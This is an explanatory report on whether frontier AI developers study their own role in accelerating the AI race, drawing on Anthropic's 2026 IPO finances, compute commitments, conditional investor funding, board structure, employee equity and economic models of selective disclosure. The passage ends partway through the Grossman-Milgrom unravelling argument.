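# Fundraising, investor expectations and whether AI developers study their own part in the AI race

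## What does it mean for an AI company to study its own part in the race?

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. They compete for customers and investors' money. Several of the people who run or work for these companies also say in public that the technology could do enormous harm, and some critics think the companies make that harm more likely by pushing one another to move faster.

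A developer could study whether its own launches and spending made other developers go faster. Outsiders know little about how often developers do such research, or how much of it they keep to themselves. Fundraising may discourage it, because a company that raises vast sums on the promise of rapid progress has a reason not to find out that rapid progress, particularly its own, is dangerous.

### The companies, the race and the money

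California's law SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). For most purposes, the term can be used more loosely to mean whoever is training the most capable general models at the moment.

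Race dynamics are the ways rivalry pushes each developer to move faster, or to spend less on safety, than it would alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines them more formally as developers or states competing to build and deploy AI quickly for advantage, which raises the risk that "they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Chips and staff time used for speed cannot also be used for testing. A developer might prefer a slower race, but it may lose if it slows down by itself. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, calls this a collective-action problem in its account of a formal model of the race.

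These pressures do not necessarily lead to harm, because a company that ships an unreliable product may lose customers or end up in court, which gives it a reason to be careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that incentives, liability and coordination can all change the outcome, and concludes that somebody has to establish the effects of competition in each particular setting.

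In a funding round, a group of investors buys shares from a company in a private sale at an agreed price. The valuation is what the whole company would cost at that price. Anthropic (2026) lists a May 2026 round in which it raised $65 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, meaning that the total includes the new cash. The investors therefore bought a little under 7% of the company. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* gives $900 billion for the same round, which matches the valuation without the new cash.

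An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The total of $81.3 billion made it the largest stock-market debut on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The $1.5 trillion valuation includes stock options and restricted stock; without them, it is about $1.1 trillion. The newspaper calls Anthropic the first major frontier developer to go public, which is fair if one excludes Google and Meta, whose AI work is part of companies that listed long ago. OpenAI has also filed to go public and, according to TheWrap, is considering a listing in 2027.

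### Four levels of admission

A developer can concede a good deal about AI and racing without having studied itself at all. A four-step scale helps to keep the concessions apart. (The sentences in quotation marks are inventions; no company wrote them.)

1. AI progress is risky. "More capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe."
2. Competition makes it riskier. "Rivalry between developers leaves everyone less time to make each system safe."
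3. Our company takes part in that competition. "We are in this race too, and we feel the pressure to keep up."
4. Our own release, spending or announcement measurably sped up the race or raised the risk. "Our spring launch led two rivals to release about ten weeks earlier than they had planned, and one of them halved its safety testing to manage it."

Self-critical race analysis is research into whether a developer's own releases, spending or statements speed up the race or raise its risks. A developer would need this research before it could honestly write a sentence like the one at level 4.

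Level 4 is needed because a company can sincerely publish levels 1 to 3 without revealing whether it sped up the race, slowed it down or had no effect on its speed. A developer in the race had no effect if every rival would have released on the same day anyway. It could even have slowed the race. In the model that UChicago Harris describes, competitors ease off when one firm credibly commits to caution.

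The research therefore counts whatever it finds. A careful study concluding that a company's launch did not change what anyone else did would answer the same question as the confession in the list, and it would be odd to give credit only for unfavorable findings.

A quick way to place a statement on the scale is to check whether it would still be true if a rival said it. "We are in this race too" would be true of any frontier developer, but "Our spring launch brought two rivals forward by ten weeks" would not.

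People in and around the industry often make statements at the lower levels. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected several in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, which is a level 1 statement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This comes close to level 3 because it includes his own lab. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build superintelligence. This is about the harshest form of level 3, though Coxon wasn't speaking for the company.

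None of the three estimated how an OpenAI or Anthropic launch had changed anybody else's schedule. This is easy to miss because people can confuse how harsh a criticism is with its level. Coxon's remark is much more damning in tone than a dry finding that one launch had shortened a rival's testing by three weeks, but a regulator, or the company's own board, could learn what a different decision would have changed only from the finding.

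Level 2 invites a different confusion, because a speaker can call competition dangerous while attributing the danger to someone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in November 2026 that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking. TheWrap reports this remark alongside his doubts about whether OpenAI and Anthropic understand each other's safety practices. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies say about AI risks, quotes the information-services firm Wolters Kluwer on "some vendors" who may be tempted to cut corners.

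A little published work exists at level 4. For its 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, OpenAI asked forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch might affect racing.

### What a level 4 study would measure

Release dates are the obvious place to start. Suppose a developer launches a model on 1 March and a rival follows on 1 April. The effect of the launch on the rival is

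(date the rival would have released anyway) − (date the rival did release).

If the rival had been planning for 1 July, the launch brought that date forward by three months, but if it had been planning for 5 April, the launch brought it forward by only four days. The public record would be the same either way. The counterfactual is the date that would have held without the launch. Nobody can observe it directly, and most of the difficulty of the exercise is in estimating it.

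Release dates alone can mislead about which AI company influenced another. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a few months before Anthropic launched its chatbot Claude. But according to Reuters reporting from June 2026, carried by Inside Retail, Claude influenced the timing of ChatGPT's release. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back for safety research. In mid-November, rumours of the project reached Altman, who told staff to release a chatbot as fast as possible. They did so about two weeks later. OpenAI officials had at one point considered March 2023 for a chat-based assistant, so if the reporting is accurate, a rumour about an unreleased product brought ChatGPT forward by three or four months.

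The account calls for some caution because it rests on four unnamed people, and a date that officials once considered is weaker evidence than one they had fixed. But it shows that a serious study would have to include internal plans, rumours and announcements as well as launches and products. It also shows that a company can speed up a race through something it chose not to release.

The developments that followed ChatGPT pose the same problem on a larger scale. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) describes how Chinese technology firms rapidly accelerated work on their own language models, with Baidu and Alibaba among those that launched chatbots between early 2023 and mid-2024. Some of those products were surely in development already. One would need to know how many, and how far along they were, before crediting or blaming OpenAI for the acceleration.

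When nobody can recover the plans, a researcher can still model them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing developers with the same developers under a common rule, and finds that when only one of them holds back, its rivals slow down less than they would under the rule. The race as a whole can therefore add much more risk than one company does, and a level 4 study tries to measure the company's part.

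A study would also track the investment that a launch attracts. Financial economists usually do this with an event study, which compares share prices in the few days around an event with the prices expected without it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies this method to 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Firms whose shares had moved most closely with AI in the preceding 13 weeks outperformed those whose shares had moved with it least. This is suggestive, but a higher share price does not by itself put chips in a rival's data centre, so a developer that wanted to know its own effect would also have to examine rivals' funding rounds and hardware orders. Other news in the same few days can also move prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which studies market reactions to the launches of two Chinese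 models, calls its own event-window returns "descriptive", and that seems about right for the method in general.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). A level 4 study needs this kind of number, but it isn't yet a finding. Better tools might have made the tests quicker without making them worse, or the company might have cut them for reasons unrelated to a rival.

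A comparison group would help to tell these apart, and a study from outside AI offers a good precedent. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examined structural biologists, who race to be the first to publish the shape of a protein. The field's shared database has objective measures of each structure's quality, so Hill and Stein could check whether rushing lowered it. The most promising proteins drew the most competition, and scientists finished those structures faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first, which suggests that the lower quality came from rushing and not just from promising proteins being harder.

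A frontier developer could copy much of this. It could compare its launches that had a rival close behind or just ahead with those that did not, looking at the days of testing, the tests that staff dropped, and the faults that surfaced after release. Its position in the race at each launch is also worth recording, because *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that the players who turn to the unsafe option are those who fall behind.

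A developer can make some of these measurements much more easily than others. It can only guess at a rival's private plans, so it has a reasonable excuse for not knowing how far it moved the rival's release date. It has no such excuse for not knowing about its own testing schedule, because it already has all the records it needs.

### Three ways the work can be missing

Suppose someone searches for a developer's level 4 study and finds nothing. Quite different histories could lie behind that.

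An AI company may not have studied its own part in the race because no manager asked for the study, or because a researcher proposed it and got no time or data. California's SB 53 doesn't obviously require such a study either. It makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but the dangers it lists are things a model might do, such as help with a weapon or escape its developer's control, and don't include a developer's effect on its rivals' pace. An absence of this kind leaves little trace, and it may be quite innocent.

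Researchers may also have studied their company's part in the race without the company publishing the work. That should have left some evidence, at least in principle, such as a draft, an internal presentation, or a former employee who remembers the result.

The company may also have published the work in a softened form. In another invented example, the draft reads "our launch brought two rivals forward by about ten weeks", and the published version reads "competitive pressure may influence release timing across the industry". The published sentence is true, but it has dropped from level 4 to level 2, and a reader who hasn't seen the draft could not tell.

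A company that publishes favourable findings and withholds, softens or never seeks unfavourable ones is usually said to practise selective disclosure. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that economic incentives may keep corporate labs from "thoroughly researching or publicizing" findings that could hurt their products in the market or with regulators. The quoted phrase covers two of the three histories, a study that was never done and a study that was done but not published, which require very different evidence. The paper's examples are harms from products in use, so it is an open question whether the argument also applies to research on racing.

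A company with $81 billion at stake in a share sale has a motive to avoid certain findings about its part in the AI race. But it might also leave such a study undone because the work is hard, withhold it because it would reveal too much to rivals, or soften it because a lawyer asked. Outsiders would see the same gap in the published research in each case, so they would need other evidence to show that money was the cause.

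## How much of a developer's value depends on rapid progress?

Investors who buy shares in a frontier developer pay mostly for sales it hasn't made yet. Anthropic had about $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025. Less than a year later, buyers in its IPO valued it at about $1.1 trillion, not counting stock options. They were betting that revenue would keep multiplying for years. Slowing down would be very expensive if that growth requires ever better models, but it might cost little if finding more customers for today's models would be enough. Investors and analysts disagree about which is true.

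### How a forecast turns into a bill

Anthropic is the easiest developer to follow here, because its S-1 (the registration statement a company files before an IPO) opened its accounts and many of its contracts to the public. The money moves roughly like this:

1. The company and its bankers forecast its sales. Anthropic mostly charges customers for how much they use its models, which its prospectus calls a "pay-for-intelligence" model, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports. A sales forecast therefore contains a guess about how capable the models will become.
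2. Bankers multiply a future year's sales by a ratio borrowed from comparable listed companies, which gives them a price for the whole company.
3. Investors buy shares at or near that price.
4. The developer spends the cash on computing power, or signs contracts promising to. It has to book much of this capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.
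5. The payments fall due, and under many of the contracts they fall due even if the sales never arrive.

Anthropic's price-to-sales ratio depends heavily on which year's sales are used. Bankers valued the company on its expected revenue two years ahead, further than they commonly look, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. By November 2026, the banks' estimate for 2028 was $270 billion to $280 billion, as Vinn, Wang and Hu report in *Exclusive-Investors flock to Anthropic IPO but question durability of AI lead*. At $1.1 trillion, buyers were paying about 4 times expected sales for 2028, or about 21 times those for 2026.

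Anyone who doubts the 2028 figure has reason to pay far less for Anthropic. The research firm New Constructs valued the company at as little as $144 billion, slightly more than the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*).

### Rising prices and rising forecasts

In 2023, investors had little besides expectations on which to value Anthropic. Menlo Ventures began investing that year, when the company had neither a product nor revenue, according to Inc. Russia. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) reports that Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, ten times its valuation in early 2024. Late that year, Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion (Nolan, 2026). The valuation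 reached $380 billion in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times. A round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI's March 2025 funding round valued it at $300 billion, and a private share sale had reportedly increased that to $500 billion by October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation that Prensa Económica's *Por qué los líderes de la IA están pidiendo frenar* puts at $852 billion.

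Forecasts rose along with these prices. In February 2025, Anthropic's base case for 2027 was revenue of $12 billion, with $34.5 billion as the optimistic case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*. It was then close to a funding deal at a $60 billion valuation. By November 2026, banks expected about $136 billion for the same year. The base-case forecast had grown elevenfold and the valuation about eighteenfold. (The comparison is loose, since a company's base case and a bank's estimate come from people with different reasons to be cautious.)

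Only part of this is hope, because Anthropic kept beating its own plans. In November 2025 it projected that it would take in $15.2 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. It took in $33 billion in the first nine months of that year, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

A price that assumes fast growth can fall when growth slows, even if the company is still growing much faster than most. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic told shareholders its revenue had risen by about 45% in three months, a third of the previous quarter's growth rate. After the company disclosed financial details at an investor event that month, some investors cut their valuation from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to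 Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for chips, data centres or cloud capacity over several years. Reports of Anthropic's total differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, so each figure should be cited with its date.

- By early June 2026, the known deals included more than $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over ten years and $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).
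- On 29 September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* put planned spending with six partners at a minimum of $518 billion over a decade. Reuters had seen a confidential draft of the prospectus.
- On 26 October, the public S-1 left the total blank. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, give a tally of the listed contracts that comes to as much as $807 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* relays a much lower count from the same filing, $542 billion to $567 billion.
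- In November, an updated prospectus gave a figure of about $900 billion. Mint has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030. A further $150 billion to $175 billion has no fixed dollar amount.

Some of the rise from $518 billion to $900 billion comes from new or larger contracts. The SpaceX deal alone grew from a maximum of $84.5 billion in the September draft to $120.5 billion in October. Some also comes from differences in what the figures count. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the $518 billion and $807 billion figures aren't interchangeable. The rise therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic nearly doubled its commitments in six weeks.

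The September draft is the clearest guide to how much Anthropic could avoid paying. Reuters reports that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic must pay at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. It also owes about $161.2 billion on largely non-cancellable leases of equipment from the chip company Broadcom. These four commitments add up to $413.7 billion, which matches the 80% Reuters reports. Most of the rest was the SpaceX deal, which Anthropic can largely end with 90 days' notice.

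The same 80% can't be applied to the November total, because that total includes contracts on other terms. If the September contracts still stand, Anthropic has a little over $400 billion in commitments it can't easily escape, and probably more. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*, an opinion column, counts $451 billion of data-centre leases that have yet to start, with rent due once they do. But Anthropic may never have to pay some of its commitments. The same column notes that Nscale, a cloud company with a $44.6 billion Anthropic contract, still lacks binding financing for it.

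Under one contract, Anthropic's borrowing would become more expensive if its revenue fell short. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) to Broadcom to cover lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, again relaying Fortune, reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses the contract's revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the extra interest would be about $1.7 billion a year. Because the conditions concern revenue, slower research would trigger these terms only if it also slowed sales.

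### OpenAI and Stargate

OpenAI's best-known plan is Stargate, the data-centre programme that it announced in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Its $500 billion total, which Reuters compares in scale with Anthropic's $518 billion, is a target for a programme whose costs the four partners expect to share. The target doesn't show how much they have built or financed, or how much OpenAI would owe if they stopped. Most of Anthropic's figure, by contrast, consists of contracts that the company has signed and must pay for itself.

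It would be better to compare the two companies' contracts directly, but OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* reports that the two companies together are expected to spend $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing power through 2030. Subtracting the roughly $450 billion that Anthropic has contracted for that period leaves about $850 billion for OpenAI. That is likely too high, since Anthropic will probably buy capacity it hasn't yet contracted for, but it suggests that OpenAI's plans are at least as ambitious as Anthropic's.

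Investors' expectations of OpenAI depend on rapid growth. The Decoder reported in November 2025 that OpenAI needed at least $100 billion of revenue in 2028 to meet those expectations, while planning to lose $47 billion that year. OpenAI projected $200 billion of revenue for 2030, the first year it expected to get past break-even.

### What a one-year delay would do

Suppose Anthropic's models improve a year later than planned, delaying its sales by a year. Most of the figures needed to estimate the cost come from Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that led the IPO. It forecasts revenue of about $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029 and more than $600 billion in 2030, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Snový nárůst tržeb, ale kladná bilance až v roce 2030*, which relays Financial Times reporting. For 2028, the midpoint of the banks' range is $275 billion.

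The example discounts later revenue at 10% a year, so $110 next year counts as $100 today. All sums are in billions of dollars, discounted to 2026.

| Year | Revenue on schedule | Discounted | Revenue one year late | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 136 | 124 | 52 | 47 |
| 2028 | 275 | 227 | 136 | 112 |
| 2029 | 442 | 332 | 275 | 207 |
| 2030 | 600 | 410 | 442 | 302 |
| Total | 1,453 | 1,093 | 905 | 668 |

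The delay removes 39% of the discounted revenue for the four years. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, gives Goldman's 2030 forecast as about $685 billion, which would raise the loss to 42%.

These forecasts deserve some suspicion. Goldman was helping to sell the shares, and its bankers presented the model orally to a prospective investor. The brokerage New Street Research expected $505 billion for 2030, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*. Vinn and colleagues report that one investor who considered the IPO but did not take part had a 2028 forecast about 30% below the banks'.

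The 39% is also a loss of revenue, which is different from a loss of value. Much of it arises because the table stops at 2030, so a one-year delay moves the $600 billion expected that year outside the table. Over an unlimited horizon, delaying every year's revenue by one year would divide the discounted total by 1.1, a loss of about 9%. A patient shareholder who was certain the delay would last only a year might not mind it much.

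About $450 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due through 2030. Paying it would take 31% of the company's revenue for 2027 to 2030 if sales came on schedule, but 50% if they came a year late, and Anthropic would still have to cover staff and other costs. Even without a delay, Goldman expects the company to spend more cash than it brings in until 2030, with an outflow of $65.7 billion in 2027, according to Realtid's *Goldman Sachs enorma prognos*.

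Shareholders also can't be certain that a bad year is only a delay, because it might mean that the whole forecast was too high. With the delay, 2028 revenue would be $136 billion, so a banker who still valued the company at 4 times that revenue would cut its value by half, from $1.1 trillion to about $540 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, make a similar calculation for a buyer at the $2 trillion valuation that investors were discussing before the price came down. The buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year over a decade if revenue in the next year came to about $193 billion, but 2.2% to 4.5%, less than US government bonds pay, if it came to about $82 billion.

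Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a February 2026 podcast that if growth is fivefold instead of tenfold, or comes a year late, "you go bankrupt" (The Business Times). He had already seemed wary of overbuilding in December 2025, when he said he preferred "the largest revenue" to "the largest data center" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic could probably survive a single year's delay. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the IPO, and New Street expected it to need no major financing because suppliers and cloud companies would pay for most of the construction. But a delay would make Anthropic more dependent on investors and suppliers when they had the most reason to doubt it.

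### Do sales need newer models?

All of these calculations depend on the questionable assumption that sales rise with capability. A September 2026 article in Hindustan Times argues that slower progress at the frontier would have "only a minimal impact on revenues". Anthropic gets most of its income from business customers, and on this view its models are already more than intelligent enough for them. Matt Murphy, the Menlo Ventures partner who led its investment in Anthropic, says that frontier models could improve 20% to 30% more slowly without changing the developers' economics, according to Inc. Russia. He has a strong financial interest in reassuring people about this, because Menlo's stake is worth about $14 billion.

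Still, Anthropic's accounts partly support him. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware. The company says in its prospectus that customer demand exceeds the available compute. A company in that position could shift some compute from training to serving customers and sell more, at least for a while.

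The longer-term effects are harder to predict. If today's best models are good enough for most businesses, cheaper models will soon be good enough too. The share of AI spending that went to frontier models fell from 53% to 45% during August 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), while Meta's Muse Spark cost $1.25. One month of data from one company is thin evidence, and the share has gone up and down before. But the drop suggests how a developer that stopped improving its models could still have a useful product and no longer be able to charge a premium for it.

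The value of rapid progress also depends on the kind of work customers need done. In 鉅亨網's *SemiAnalysis創辦人揭AI產業真相*, Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, distinguishes routine tasks from open-ended ones. For a routine task such as checking documents, a customer can wait for a cheaper model that meets the same standard. For agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, he thinks the newest and most expensive model often costs less overall because it needs fewer tokens and attempts. Falling behind would therefore hurt a developer's sales for agents more than its sales for routine work.

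Anthropic's weaker third quarter looks like a small test of how much a developer's value depends on rapid progress. The blogger thezvi blames it partly on users' dislike of several Anthropic models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had risen tenfold since early August. But companies were also capping their AI bills, and some large customers were moving staff to in-house tools, so it's unclear how much of the slowdown came from the models.

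At worst for Anthropic, its customers went to rivals with better or cheaper products. That is weak evidence of what they would have done if every developer had slowed down together, which is the case discussed in the Hindustan Times article. Both sides could be right, because a developer may lose sales quickly if it slows alone but few if the whole industry slows, at least among customers who are happy with what they have.

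Goldman's $600 billion forecast for 2030, however, is more than seven times the $81 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at its October pace, and nobody has shown that current models could support it. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) quotes investment strategists with opposing views. Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets says that technology valuations assume a relentless pace of model development. Billy Leung of Global X thinks that a slower pace would help companies make money from what they have already built.

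For a developer considering whether to study its own part in the race, the cost of slowing down probably depends mostly on whether its rivals slow down too. Evidence that the whole industry moves too fast would support a common rule, which might cost the developer little. But if the developer found that its own launches made rivals hurry, it would have a reason to slow down alone while its expenses continued.

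## How could investors' expectations change what researchers study?

Investors' expectations can change what a frontier developer's researchers study only through something inside the company, since investors don't assign research projects themselves. It could be a condition in a funding contract, a director or executive who reviews research, a budget, the shares that staff own, or a researcher's guess about what the company would rather not hear. There is good public evidence that most of these exist, but much less that any of them has stopped a study of the AI race.

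### Money that arrives on conditions

In 2025, SoftBank made half of a planned investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI depend on OpenAI changing how it was organised. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank and its co-investors would pay $10 billion in April. They would pay up to $30 billion more in December if OpenAI had by then recapitalised its for-profit arm, which meant replacing its rules on how investors share in profits. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the December payment would fall to $10 billion.

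OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its own share on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank's condition may not have changed OpenAI's decision to restructure, because OpenAI had its own reasons to want it. The restructuring would clear the way for an eventual public offering, according to a report that Reuters (2025) relayed but could not verify.

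Some later deals have conditions more closely related to the pace of development. In April 2026, Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon committed $5 billion to Anthropic and up to $20 billion more tied to "certain commercial milestones", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, which cites CNBC.

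Amazon's February 2026 deal with OpenAI also has a deadline. Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion first and $35 billion later. GeekWire, which read the filings, reports that Amazon must invest the $35 billion if OpenAI files to go public or reaches a milestone redacted from the public version. The obligation ends on 31 December 2028, so OpenAI could lose the money if it has done neither by then. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI wasn't signing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire takes as a sign that the milestone isn't AGI. But his comment doesn't rule out a payment triggered by AGI.

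Conditional funding is well documented, but its effect on research is only plausible. None of the published terms mentions research, though they could still affect it indirectly, because a developer that slowed down after an unfavourable finding might miss a target and lose a payment. Outsiders can't say how likely this is while the targets are secret.

### Directors, executives and budgets

Anthropic's outside shareholders could not vote to stop a study. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and the shares held mainly by Anthropic's big business partners carry no vote. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of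 people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That would give them some legal protection if they approved a study that could lower the share price.

The protection is incomplete, however. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Unlike the trustees, founders and employees have money at stake in Anthropic's share price.

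Dario Amodei addressed the worry on the day the shares began trading. He wrote that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the IPO made this easier by strengthening the company's finances. He has a point, because a company with plenty of cash can refuse an investor more easily than one that needs another funding round soon. But his pledge covers how Anthropic trains and releases models, not what it will study or publish about its effect on rivals.

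Executives and their staff can also influence research by deciding what the company publishes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, alleged that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in these decisions (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This is one former employee's account, and in it he doesn't attribute the change to investors.

Budgets are easier to document. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Goldman quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had been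 working on the safety of future AGI remained.

Leike blamed the company's priorities, which investors may or may not have shaped. A study of the race would also need different resources from his team's work. Alignment research can need thousands of chips, but a researcher could study launch schedules with a spreadsheet, some interviews and access to internal plans. Losing a few governance researchers would probably harm that work more than losing a lot of computing power.

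### Staff who own shares

Developers pay their staff partly in shares, so a researcher whose work lowers the company's valuation also lowers her own wealth. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff often have to wait for a tender offer, such as OpenAI's in October 2025, in which the company arranges for investors to buy their shares at a set price. A researcher who published an unwelcome finding a month before a tender offer could lower the price for all her colleagues, who might not get another chance to sell for a year.

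A public listing loosens this constraint slowly. When Anthropic went public, most existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. One with $10 million in shares could sell $1 million worth immediately, but the value of most of the rest still depended on the share price.

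Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life and from revealing that they had signed. If they refused, its documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. It could also exclude former staff from tender offers, which would leave them with valuable equity and no practical way to sell it.

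Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in its documents and that he was embarrassed by it. The company then told former employees it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would give current and former staff equal access to tender offers.

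The evidence is strongest for this route because the contracts themselves attached a financial penalty to criticism. The agreements could also have kept former employees from discussing an unpublished study they knew of. But they covered criticism of every kind, and there is no public evidence that investors asked for them. Kokotajlo refused despite the very large sum at stake, so financial pressure doesn't always work.

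### Researchers who guess what is welcome

A researcher who expects her managers to dislike a study may never propose it. Kokotajlo described a similar effect to Goldman, saying that the majority's opinion and people's incentives both shape which views seem reasonable inside a company. He therefore wasn't surprised that AI companies conclude that humanity would benefit if they won the race.

Nobody has measured this effect, which would leave little trace. The same pattern could arise without fear. People who think a developer is making the race worse are less likely to join that developer and more likely to leave, so those who remain may sincerely think the question is settled. This explanation is plausible, but one former employee's impression is weak evidence for it.

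### When silence is safe

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the similar decision of whether a company should tell investors something it knows about its own value. Their models show when a developer could withhold a finding about the AI race without investors penalizing it.

Suppose that a developer has finished a level 4 study, and that investors would value the company at anywhere from $900 billion to $1,100 billion if they saw the result. Every value in that range is equally likely. (These numbers are invented.)

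Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, considered companies that cannot lie, can publish at no cost, and are known to have the information. The argument goes like this:

1. If the developer stays silent, investors start by assuming an average result and value it at $1,000 billion.
2. A developer with a better result than that would publish it. Silence must therefore mean a result between $900 billion and $1,000 billion, so investors lower their estimate to $950 billion.
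3. A developer with a result worth $960 billion now gains by publishing. So does every other developer above $950 billion, and the estimate for silence falls to $925 billion.
4. This continues until silence brings the lowest possible valuation, $900 billion.

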